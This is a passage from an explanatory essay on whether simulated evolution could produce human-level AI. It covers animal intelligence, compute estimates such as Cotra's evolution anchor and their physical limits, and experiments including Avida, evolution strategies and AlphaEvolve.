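None of these animals can do what people do, and Hannun points out that any inference from nature about human-like intelligence rests on a sample of one. Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, treats this as a sign that the last step was extraordinarily hard. He notes that John Maynard Smith counted human language among eight major transitions in the history of life, and that it affected only our species, while the other seven affected between thousands and billions. Miles concludes that there is a break in the scale between other apes' intelligence and ours, and that crossing it was a one-in-a-billion event.

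Miles's figure of one billion is roughly the number of animal species that have ever lived. This is the wrong number to use because it includes species such as beetles as failed attempts at language. If we count only lineages that had brains like a crow's or an elephant's, there may have been about ten attempts, and one success in ten isn't remarkable. Miles may be right that there is a break, but we can't infer from the number of species how hard it was to cross.

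Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans may also be the only species on Earth with human-level intelligence because the first species to reach that level prevents others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions, outlasted every other human-like species, and established themselves as the dominant toolmakers. If this is typical, most civilisations will find no equally intelligent species on their planet, even where intelligence evolves easily.

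We should hardly expect a second species to reach human-level intelligence so soon after us. Suppose four other lineages are suitable and each would take an average of 50 million years to reach that level. The chance that any of them would do so within 100,000 years of us is less than 1%, even if we left them all alone.

The long wait before the first species reached human-level intelligence is more informative. Suppose that five lineages, including ours, had brains like these for 10 million years before any of them reached that level. If a lineage needed a million years on average to get there, the chance of waiting that long would be e^−50, or about one in 5 × 10^21. If it needed 50 million years, the chance would be 37%. The step from such brains to human-level intelligence was therefore probably not quick, but the wait sets no upper limit on how hard it was.

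Dolphins weaken the selection-effect explanation a little. An animal without hands might have a human-level mind and never develop technology, so it would not have stopped us from evolving. Some toothed whales have had large brains for many millions of years, and as far as anyone can tell, none has reached human-level intelligence. The selection effect doesn't explain that. It may mean that the last step to human-level intelligence is hard, or only that an animal that can't make things gains too little from further intelligence.

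Other human species come closest to a second case of human-level intelligence evolving. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, and part of the increase in size seems to have happened after our lineages separated. But our common ancestor already had a much larger brain than any living nonhuman ape, so Neanderthals evolved at most the last part of the increase independently.

### Gould, Conway Morris and a bacterium

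In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life by about 500 million years and letting it run again. He thought that luck had largely decided which groups of early animals survived, so a second run would almost certainly not produce humans or anything with minds like ours. Simon Conway Morris, whose research on early animals featured prominently in Gould's book, disagreed. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he collected many cases of convergence, such as the similar eyes of octopuses and people, and argued that evolution on a suitable planet would almost inevitably produce something like human intelligence. He also thought that suitable planets might be extremely rare.

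Gould and Conway Morris were partly arguing about different things. Gould is convincing about particular species, since a slightly different history would surely have produced no *Homo sapiens*. Conway Morris is more convincing about general abilities, such as seeing and learning. These matter more to the evolutionary argument because it doesn't need evolution to produce humans again. But a list of convergences leaves out anything that evolved only once, including human-level intelligence.

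Biologists can rerun evolution on a small scale with bacteria. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. All twelve evolved faster growth in their new environment, much as Conway Morris might have expected. Only one, after more than 30,000 generations, evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its liquid, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, only samples from later generations evolved the ability again. Earlier mutations seem to have made it more likely to evolve, which supports Gould.

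In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew similar bacteria under conditions that strongly favoured any that could use citrate. They obtained 46 separate strains with the ability, some within 100 generations. A change that had looked like a rare accident became routine once selection favoured it directly. Evolving this ability is far simpler than evolving a brain, because the bacteria already had the necessary gene and only had to switch it on. Still, the result is a good reason for caution about calling a step hard when selection may seldom have favoured it.

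### The stretch that looks easy

The evidence from intelligent animals is strongest for the middle stage of the evolution of intelligence, from the first simple nervous systems to brains capable of complex learning, memory and some tool use. Octopuses evolved separately from us through almost all of this stage. Birds separately evolved much of the later part, even if they inherited some of their neurons from earlier ancestors, and elephants and dolphins started from an early mammal's brain. This stage probably did not take extraordinary luck, at least for animals that started with the nervous system of the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses.

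Maria put a 20% chance on an extremely hard step somewhere in this stretch. She shouldn't rule that out, because the animals' brains may differ from ours in some crucial way. If she keeps a quarter of that 20%, her probability that intelligence was not hard to evolve rises from 50% to about 59%. Most of her remaining doubt is about what came before the first brains and about the step from a raven's intelligence to a person's. No other species has made that step independently, so the evidence about it has to come from elsewhere, including machines.

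## The computation needed to repeat evolution

The intelligence of octopuses and crows suggests that evolution could get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. Even so, evolution took more than half a billion years and a vast number of animals to do it. According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, computers will soon be fast enough to match that search. Assessing this claim requires an estimate of how large the search was.

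### Ten trillion trillion neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. This excludes most of the organisms that have ever lived, since about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and other cells without a nucleus are alive today, compared with 10^19 insects. They leave these cells out because a programmer can run a computer on mains electricity and doesn't have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy. They count neurons instead of animals because testing the candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain means letting it develop, learn and think.

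A honeybee has almost a million neurons, a fruit fly about 100,000, and many smaller insects only a few thousand. If all 10^19 insects had as many as a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to allow for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Humans hardly affect this figure, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who together had fewer than 10^18 neurons.

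The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second simulated. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million. Dividing the cell into many compartments multiplies that figure by 1,000 to 10,000, while modelling whole groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple model. The estimates therefore range from 1 to about 10^10 FLOP per neuron for each second simulated.

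To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than real time. Simulating 10^25 neurons at that speed takes as much computation as simulating 10^34 at normal speed, so the computer needs between 10^34 and 10^44 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44. Their upper figure is right, but the lower one is a thousand times too low for their own inputs, since it allows only a thousandth of an operation per neuron per simulated second.

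The mistake affects their comparison with real computers. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would go from the K computer's speed to almost 10^31 FLOP per second in a century, to 10^34 in about 120 years, and to 10^44 in nearly 190.

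### A billion trillion worms

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), but to predict when people could afford to train "transformative" AI. She used the term for software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the computation needed to train such a system with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One was the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. Another, the evolution anchor, was the computation performed by all animal brains since the first neurons.

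Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's derivation of the computation performed over the course of evolution. The first neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She takes the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at a time, and she assumes that each performs about 10,000 FLOP per second, which makes 10^25 FLOP per second together and 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. Today's seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, would add almost as much as the worms, but for most of that time there were few people or none.

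The derivation gives 10^41 for this anchor, although Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts it at 10^45.

The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure is about 33 FLOP per second per neuron, near the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Her total is still lower than any of theirs, once their arithmetic is corrected, because 10^21 worms have only about 3 × 10^23 neurons.

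Cotra did not expect anyone to use 10^41 FLOP. The anchor represents the hypothesis that our training methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and she gave it only 10% of the weight in her forecast. Ahuja and Schmidt call it a "soft upper bound" in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, assuming that human engineers search at least as efficiently as evolution did. The worm calculation does not support this assumption, which is the same kind of premise about engineers that the argument from problem difficulty needs.

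### The gap to the largest training runs

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers of newer models may have used more without publishing enough information for an estimate. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

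Shulman and Bostrom's figures are rates per second, so to compare them with a training run we multiply them by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in the year of running time they assume. The last column of the table assumes that fivefold growth continues from Grok 4 without a break.

| Estimate | Total FLOP | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure, as published | 3 × 10^38 | 17 |
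| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10^41 | 20 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure, corrected | 3 × 10^41 | 21 |
| The same neurons, with the simple model | 3 × 10^44 | 25 |
| The same neurons, with the Hodgkin-Huxley model | 4 × 10^47 | 30 |
| The same neurons, with the most detailed model | 3 × 10^51 | 35 |

Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4, but at this rate developers would reach it in the mid-2040s. They would reach the computation needed for the most detailed simulation only fifteen years later. Epoch AI's margin of error for the growth rate is four- to sixfold a year, so reaching Cotra's anchor could take between 18 and 24 years.

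These dates are not credible, because the growth depends on things that can't keep increasing for so long. One is the length of training runs, since a developer who lets a run go on for years may be overtaken by a rival who starts later with better chips. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and says growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Without that third, growth falls to about threefold a year and the wait for 10^41 rises to 31 years.

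Another is the developers' share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reports that leading AI companies could acquire a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that speeding up chip production enough would require dramatic economic changes.

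Suppose a large training run costs $100 million, and computing keeps getting ten times cheaper every 6.7 years, the pace that Shulman and Bostrom describe. For the computation per run to grow fivefold a year, developers would have to multiply their spending by about 3.5 each year. By the time they reached 10^41 FLOP, a run would cost around 2 × 10^19 dollars, more than 100,000 times what the world economy produces in a year. If spending rose a thousandfold and then stopped, the remaining increase would have to come from cheaper computing, which would take roughly 75 years at that pace.

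Energy is an even firmer limit. Good AI chips perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, so 10^41 operations would take 10^29 joules. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that the energy available to Earth from sunlight is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, so the calculation would need all of it for 25,000 years.

Better chips would help a great deal, but physics limits how much. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. If each operation erases 100 to 1,000 bits, even conventional chips that reached this minimum would need 50 to 500 times the energy the world now uses in a year to repeat evolution. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but nobody has built a large one.

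Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, is more optimistic, suggesting that even the most demanding of Cotra's milestones will probably become affordable this century if AI models keep growing and becoming more efficient at the rates she assumed. This claim depends on the efficiency gains, since people seem much more likely to find a way to do evolution's work with far less computation than to perform 10^41 operations.

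### What a programmer could skip

A programmer, like a breeder, can select for intelligence in every generation, which natural selection did not do. Much of natural selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems, and in very dangerous environments animals died before learning gave them a net benefit. A programmer can leave out parasites and these dangers, and gradually make the tests of intelligence harder.

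Helpful mutations also spread slowly in nature. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* gives the average number of generations a helpful mutation needs to spread through a population of N, if it spreads at all, as 2 ln(N)/s, where s is its advantage. With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. A programmer who recognised the improvement could copy it into every candidate in the next generation. Doing this every time would be unwise, because a population of near-identical candidates can easily get stuck on a local optimum, but even cautious copying would be much faster than natural selection.

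Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, whereas a programmer can record which changes failed and stop trying them. The record might show that certain kinds of change tend to have similar effects, so the program could predict which new variants were worth testing.

Skipping the evolution of cells may leave out more than it seems to. Shulman and Bostrom mention an objection from Eric Baum, who argues that some progress relevant to AI came before brains, in how the genome is organised. Some genes switch whole groups of other genes on or off, so one mutation can change an animal in a coordinated way. A programmer who starts with neurons has to supply an equally good way of describing a brain, or most mutations will produce brains that don't work.

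Hannun points out that starting the simulation later leaves less evolution to simulate but requires the programmer to specify a more complicated organism. He suggests that the best compromise may be to start with the first large multicellular organisms, which are still fairly simple. Shulman and Bostrom start at roughly the same point.

Starting much later would reduce the computation far more. Suppose 100,000 members of the human lineage were alive at any time since it split from the chimpanzee lineage about seven million years ago. If each of their brains performed 10^15 FLOP per second, Cotra's figure for a modern person, together they would have performed about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, around five million times less than her total for all animals. But the programmer would need an ape's brain to start from, and someone who could program one would already have solved most of the problem.

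Shulman and Bostrom write that, for all anyone knows, these savings could together reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 orders of magnitude would bring even the most detailed simulation in the table down to about the amount of computation used to train Grok 4. After a reduction of five, the least demanding version of their calculation would still need six billion times that amount. The claim that people will soon be able to repeat evolution is therefore plausible if the savings are the largest in this range, but false if they are the smallest.

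Estimates of the separate savings can't safely be multiplied together, because the savings may overlap or conflict. If better-targeted selection saved a factor of 1,000 and quicker tests saved another 1,000, multiplying them would lower the evolution anchor to 10^35. But a quick test may miss the abilities that the programmer wants to select, just as Tryon's mazes picked out rats that were good at mazes.

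### Worlds for the brains to live in

Both estimates count only the computation inside brains. Sempere objects that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so a simulation must also compute the animal's surroundings. A program that learns to play Go, for example, must keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. He is unsure how much computation this would add. The game *Minecraft* needs around 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while simulating a planet with a detailed atmosphere could require far more than today's supercomputers can provide.

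Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the computation Sempere's examples would need over a billion years. Running the hardware for *Minecraft* would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer that simulates the atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29, both far less than 10^41.

That comparison is too favourable, because it includes only one *Minecraft* world, shared by 10^21 worms. If every worm needed its own surroundings in that much detail, simulating them would take fifty million times as much computation as simulating the worms' neurons, and the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48. A worm can presumably manage with a much simpler world than a human player, but an ape might not. The computation needed for the environment therefore depends on how many animals can share it and how much of it each one can perceive.

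Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, notes that the simulated brains also need bodies, or some other way to sense and affect their world. She adds that the programmer needs a space of possible brain designs as rich as the one evolution searched. Real brains have complicated wiring that can change during an animal's life, and nobody knows how to specify all the possibilities. She doesn't estimate how much computation such a rich space would require. Specifying the space might be the more serious problem, since a search can't find a human-level design if its encoding can't represent one.

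Robots would let the candidates use the real world instead of a simulated one. Shulman and Bostrom reject this because robots of ordinary size can't live faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take them millions of years. The robots would also have to survive and reproduce in the wild.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further than Sempere and argues that Cotra's bound may be vastly too low. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the post proposes simulating every molecule, because evolution changes DNA and DNA affects the whole body. It assumes 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, allows one operation per atom per second, and multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that one operation per atom per second is far too few and that the factor of a million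 is arbitrary.

A simulation doesn't need that much detail unless intelligence depends on it. Shulman and Bostrom would rather evolve intelligence in an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning and problem-solving, because they doubt that the environment most like nature is the best one. They think a good test might need far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain throughout its life. Programs that prove theorems or play simple games already develop in very abstract worlds, but it isn't known whether a general intelligence could.

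Ege Erdil starts from the Earth's energy supply to avoid choosing a level of detail. Landauer's principle gives the maximum number of bits that this energy could have erased. Erdil then reduces this number greatly, because each operation takes many erasures, living things are far less efficient than the limit, and most sunlight has nothing to do with evolution. He arrives at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Each reduction is uncertain, and together they allow anything from about 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

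Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical limit with the efficiency of real bodies and brains. Using the human brain gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and using the whole human body gives 2 × 10^40, their preferred upper bound. Both are close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because their method and Cotra's both depend on guesses about how much computing a brain does. They also say that the energy approach probably leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, because simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself uses.

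### If Earth was lucky

The estimates so far assume that one run of evolution would be enough. If human-level intelligence usually fails to evolve, a programmer may need many runs to get one success. In the median version of Hanson's model of expanding civilisations, as described by Ahuja and Schmidt, there is about one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets. Simulating that many planets would take 10^61 FLOP, using Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for each.

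Running one simulated world for longer can raise the chance of success with much less computation than running many worlds. In Carter's model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows with the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a world that lasts about 2,000 times as long has as good a chance as 10^20 separate worlds, and the computation needed rises to about 2 × 10^44 FLOP. With three steps, it would have to last about five million times as long, and with twelve, only about fifty times. A programmer can keep a simulated sun shining indefinitely, whereas the time available on real planets is limited because their stars burn out.

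Erdil combines Hanson's model with the observation that one long computation is more useful than many short ones, and raises the estimate by at most a factor of 10^6 to account for luck. He also argues that no correction may be needed, because the abilities that make people intelligent developed within the last ten million years, probably too recently to include a hard step. This conclusion is less certain if steps can be undone. If the odds were one in 10^1000, spread over six steps, even a single world would have to run about 10^167 times as long.

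### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, rejected Cotra's whole method. As Ahuja and Schmidt describe his argument, progress in AI comes from new paradigms, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Knowing how much computation a 2020 method would need therefore does little to help predict when people will succeed with a later one. For example, enormous computers would not have made Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as capable as GPT-3.

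In *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's approach to a Victorian scientist predicting space travel from the growth of ships. If ships keep growing, one will eventually be as large as the moon, but their size has no bearing on when someone will build a rocket.

According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki summary of the debate, Yudkowsky thought that Moravec had gone wrong by ignoring the computation needed for training, and that the right anchor lies between the computation used by evolution and that used in a human childhood. Evolution finds good designs largely by chance, whereas a child's brain learns as much as it can from each experience. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to make training more like childhood and so greatly reduce the computation it needs.

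Carl Shulman and others replied that software improvements mostly depend on hardware. On this view, researchers find good methods fairly soon after they have enough computing power to try them, so the growth of computing is still a useful guide. Cotra had defended a narrower claim, that researchers could probably train a transformative system within a few years of trying, using 2020 methods and an amount of computation between a human lifetime's and evolution's. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't refute this, because the 2020 methods might still have worked even if someone discovers better ones.

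Cotra's method has since held up better than her dates. Her original median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050 (Cotra 2022). Astral Codex Ten's retrospective reports that progress has been fairly smooth, without the kind of change Yudkowsky seemed to predict. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they made it around three times as efficient. With updated numbers, a later version of her model puts AGI in 2030. Yudkowsky was apparently right that her dates were too late, though not because of a new paradigm.

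This does little to test the evolution anchor. The retrospective finds that removing the highest and lowest anchors barely changes the forecast, so the accuracy of her model depends little on the figure for evolution. The threefold gain in efficiency also comes from language models, which learn by gradient descent from text that people wrote, and programs for evolving brains may not improve at the same rate.

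### An upper bound on what?

Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation that evolution took to produce human intelligence and the computation people would need to evolve it on modern computers. For the first, 10^41 FLOP is a reasonable estimate if we count only the activity of neurons and accept an error of several orders of magnitude in either direction.

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP isn't a strict upper bound on the computation needed to repeat evolution. A faithful simulation would also need computation for bodies and surroundings, and perhaps for repeated attempts if evolution's success depended on luck. A badly designed search might use 10^41 FLOP and produce nothing. The estimate is an upper bound only if programmers can search at least as efficiently as nature, environments that take little computation to simulate are good enough, and the steps to be repeated were not extremely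 improbable.

The evolution anchor is an even worse forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model largely restates the assumption that computing power will keep growing, since with enough growth even a simulation of all animal evolution becomes feasible. Astral Codex Ten replied that this was one background assumption among many and that AI seems likely to reach human level before the growth stops. That is a fair defence of the smaller anchors, but reaching the evolution anchor would take many more decades of growth, which might run into physical limits first.

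Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of Cotra's report, would reduce the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. If engineers have better methods, the computation needed to repeat evolution will have little influence on when they succeed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, think that trends in computing power help to predict the future of AI, but they want independent researchers to test the models based on those trends. For the evolution anchor, the most useful test would measure how much less computation a well-designed search needs than natural selection used to solve the same, smaller problem.

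## What simulated evolution has produced

Programmers have been running small simulations of evolution since the 1960s. These runs use far less computation than natural evolution did, and most are designed to produce something much narrower than intelligence. They can still show what selection achieves by itself and how much people have to build in beforehand.

### One round of an evolutionary algorithm

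Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and has five items to choose from. A rope weighs 2 kg and is worth 3 points to her, a stove 3 kg and 4 points, food 4 kg and 6 points, a tent 5 kg and 8 points, and a torch 1 kg and 2 points. An evolutionary algorithm could look for the most valuable pack like this:

1. Encode each pack as five digits, in the order above, with 1 for an item she takes and 0 for an item she leaves. The string 01010 means the stove and the tent.
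2. Vary the strings. The first generation is random, say 11000, 10110, 00101 and 01010.
3. Evaluate each string by adding up its points, with zero for any pack over 10 kg. The four strings score 7, 0, 8 and 12.
4. Select the two best, 00101 and 01010, as parents.
5. Repeat from the second step, now making the variants from the parents. Cutting both after the third digit and swapping the ends gives 00110 and 01001. A random mutation then changes the last digit of 00110, which makes 00111.

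This last pack holds the food, the tent and the torch. It weighs exactly 10 kg and scores 16, the best possible score. The mutation was lucky. The hiker could have checked all 32 possible packs, but with 300 items she couldn't check every combination.

A programmer can evolve a neural network by making the string a list of the network's connection strengths. But Gutai and Gorochowski (2021) point out in *How biological concepts and evolutionary theories are inspiring advances in machine intelligence* that the human genome holds only about 1.5 gigabytes, too little to list trillions of connections. Genes instead guide growth, and a single mutation in them can change all four legs of an animal at once. A method called HyperNEAT imitates this by evolving a small network that generates the connection pattern of a larger one, and it has produced well-coordinated four-legged walking.

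### How much the designer assumes

Some researchers let organisms evolve in an artificial world, others evolve a solution to a set task, as in the hiker's case, and others try to evolve how a system learns or improves. Hannun ranks these projects by how much the designer assumes, where an assumption is any modelling choice that narrows the outcomes the system can reach.

| Starting point | What the designer supplies | What evolves or learns |
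|---|---|---|
| Emergent evolution | The basic rules of an artificial world | Everything else, including the ability to reproduce |
| Meta-evolutionary algorithm | A first population and first versions of the encoding, the fitness function and reproduction | The population and at least one of those three components |
| Evolutionary algorithm | A fixed encoding, fitness function and method of reproduction | The population only |
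| Machine learning | Usually one network layout, a goal and a training method | The connection strengths |

Each row assumes more than the one above it and should need less computation. But a designer who assumes more may unknowingly rule out designs that would have worked. Hannun suspects that meta-evolutionary algorithms offer the best compromise, because they start with working reproduction but can still improve it. In 2021, he wrote that ordinary evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning.

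### Programs that copy themselves

Richard Lenski, who started the long-running experiment on *E. coli*, has also studied evolution in Avida, an artificial world whose organisms are short programs that copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues filled each world with 3,600 copies of an ancestor they had written by hand. Fifteen of its 50 instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors sometimes changed, added or deleted an instruction, and every new program replaced one nearby.

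Programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants. The researchers also gave extra running speed to any program that performed one of nine logical operations on strings of 0s and 1s. The easiest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 digits and marks every position where they agree. The programs had only one built-in logical instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times in the right arrangement.

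After the equivalent of about 16,000 generations, EQU had evolved in 23 of 50 worlds. In another 50 worlds, the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, and it never evolved. More programs arose in these worlds, about 21 million each on average compared with 12 million, but selection did not favor keeping the simpler operations from which EQU could be built. No particular simple operation was essential, however. When the researchers withdrew the reward for one or two of them at a time, EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 worlds.

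Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent change by change. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of those 111 steps, 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU stopped working when the researchers reversed that step. Only two programs ever had this harmful change, which selection hadn't favoured, and one of them happened to produce the next mutation in time.

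Avida is good evidence that selection without foresight can build a complicated function that no programmer wrote. People supplied the copying program, the instruction set and a graded series of rewards. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that this rigged the experiment, and they answer that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages. That is a fair answer in biology, but it is less reassuring for anyone trying to evolve a mind. A fitness function that rewarded only human-level performance would probably fail, as the worlds that rewarded only EQU did. The programmer would have to find a series of easier tests that leads to human-level performance, or build a world that supplies one.

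### Evolving a network's connections

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to move simulated bodies and play Atari video games. They made many copies of one network, changed the connection strengths of each copy slightly at random, and let each copy play. The next network was the old one, shifted towards the changes that had gone with high scores. In symbols:

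new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (n × σ)

Here θ is the list of connection strengths, n is the number of copies, σ is the typical size of the changes, εᵢ is the random change in copy i before scaling by σ, Fᵢ is that copy's score, and α sets how much the network's connection strengths are adjusted. Suppose a network has a single connection of strength 2.0, and two copies with strengths 2.1 and 1.9 score 14 and 10. With σ = 0.1, ε₁ is +1 and ε₂ is −1, so the fraction is (14 − 10) / (2 × 0.1) = 20. If α is 0.005, the connection strength increases by 0.1 to 2.1.

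The copies can run on separate machines that exchange only their scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. Some humanoids learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with the gradient-based method they used for comparison. On Atari, evolution strategies used about three times as much play as another gradient-based method, beating its published results in 23 games and doing worse in 28. They scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player earns nothing until completing a long series of correct moves. The same difficulty stopped EQU from evolving when nothing simpler earned a reward.

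These networks started with random connections, not those of a trained model, but people chose each network's layout, task and score. They also had to make the networks easier to evolve, because in some games random changes mostly produced players that made the same move whatever was on the screen. The experiment shows that selection can train a network without exact gradients. But each network learned only one game or one way of moving, which is far short of general intelligence.

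### Selection compared with gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error and adjusts all the connections to reduce it. A mixing desk with 1,000 knobs and a judge who scores the sound can illustrate how this differs from selection. Someone using selection turns all the knobs slightly at random and gets back one number. If they only learn whether the new setting is better, they gain at most one bit of information. Someone using gradient descent gets a list showing which way to turn every knob and how much each one matters. Compiling that list by moving one knob at a time would take 1,001 trials.

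Calculating the gradient takes surprisingly little computation for the information it provides. Salimans and colleagues estimate that leaving it out saves about two-thirds of the computation per trial, so including it roughly triples the work. With the gradient, each trial of a network with a billion connections yields a billion numbers instead of one.

The gap was much smaller in the Atari and walking experiments, where evolution strategies usually needed less than ten times as much data as gradient-based methods. The gradient-based methods also had to estimate by trial and error how the network's connections affected the score, because the score depended on the game as well as the network. When a network learns to predict the next word of a text, the effect of a small change in each connection on the error can be calculated exactly for every word. Selection is therefore at a far greater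 disadvantage in the kind of training that produces language models.

Selection can also do better than the number of connections suggests. Salimans and colleagues give the example of copying a model's inputs, which doubles its connections. This makes the problem no harder, because the number of directions that matter stays the same.

In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to improve language models with billions of connections, and needed only about 30 variants per generation. Testing so few random changes to so many connections would normally give almost no information about which changes help. Presumably, gradient descent on human text had already brought these models to a point where many different small changes would help. Selection made the models better at particular tasks, but it did not give them their command of language.

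Later that year, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed to run the variants. They used populations of up to hundreds of thousands to train a small language model from scratch, with whole-number arithmetic, which is difficult to use with gradient descent. This model learned through selection alone, but its fitness function measured how well it predicted text that people had written, and it remained far weaker than ordinary language models.

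Selection still has advantages where slopes are misleading or don't exist. If a task involves thousands of actions and a reward only at the end, the noise in a standard gradient estimate grows with the number of actions, but the noise in evolution strategies doesn't. Selection can also choose between designs that differ in kind, such as two computer programs, which have no slope between them. Gutai and Gorochowski recommend combining the methods, using evolution to find a network's layout and gradient descent to tune its connections. This resembles the division of work between natural selection and learning in animals.

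### Mutations from a language model

The best-known recent results come from systems in which a language model writes the mutations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The user supplies a starting program and code that scores any revised version. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs so far, gives them and their scores to Google's Gemini models, and asks for an improvement. It runs the new program, stores it with its score and repeats the process.

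AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improving on it in about 20%. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar open-source system, reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's on five of nine problems.

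These results are impressive, but they do not show that blind selection is enough. Mutations in Avida were random copying errors, whereas those in AlphaEvolve are suggestions from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, used small language models and needed millions of suggestions. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it does better as the language model improves. Its search for faster multiplication also began with a program that used gradient descent.

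People also supply much of the direction. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve also works only where a computer can score the answers, which rules out problems that need manual experiments.

Selection adds something to the language model's suggestions, though less than a rising score may imply. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only four to six revisions from the starting one, compared with 344 in the Avida line of descent.

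Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 moments when a run had set a new record and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times for each. The new programs almost never matched the original, but they typically reached about three-quarters of its score. The prompts contained earlier programs that had survived selection, so selection may have contributed more than the remaining quarter.

In a further test, researchers took single programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only their numbers, using 24 trials of a standard tuning method. In 13 of 15 cases, the result was at least as good as the best program of the whole run. Much of the later progress therefore came from finding better numbers, which doesn't require evolution. The runs also wasted effort, since about 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

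### Agents that rewrite their own code

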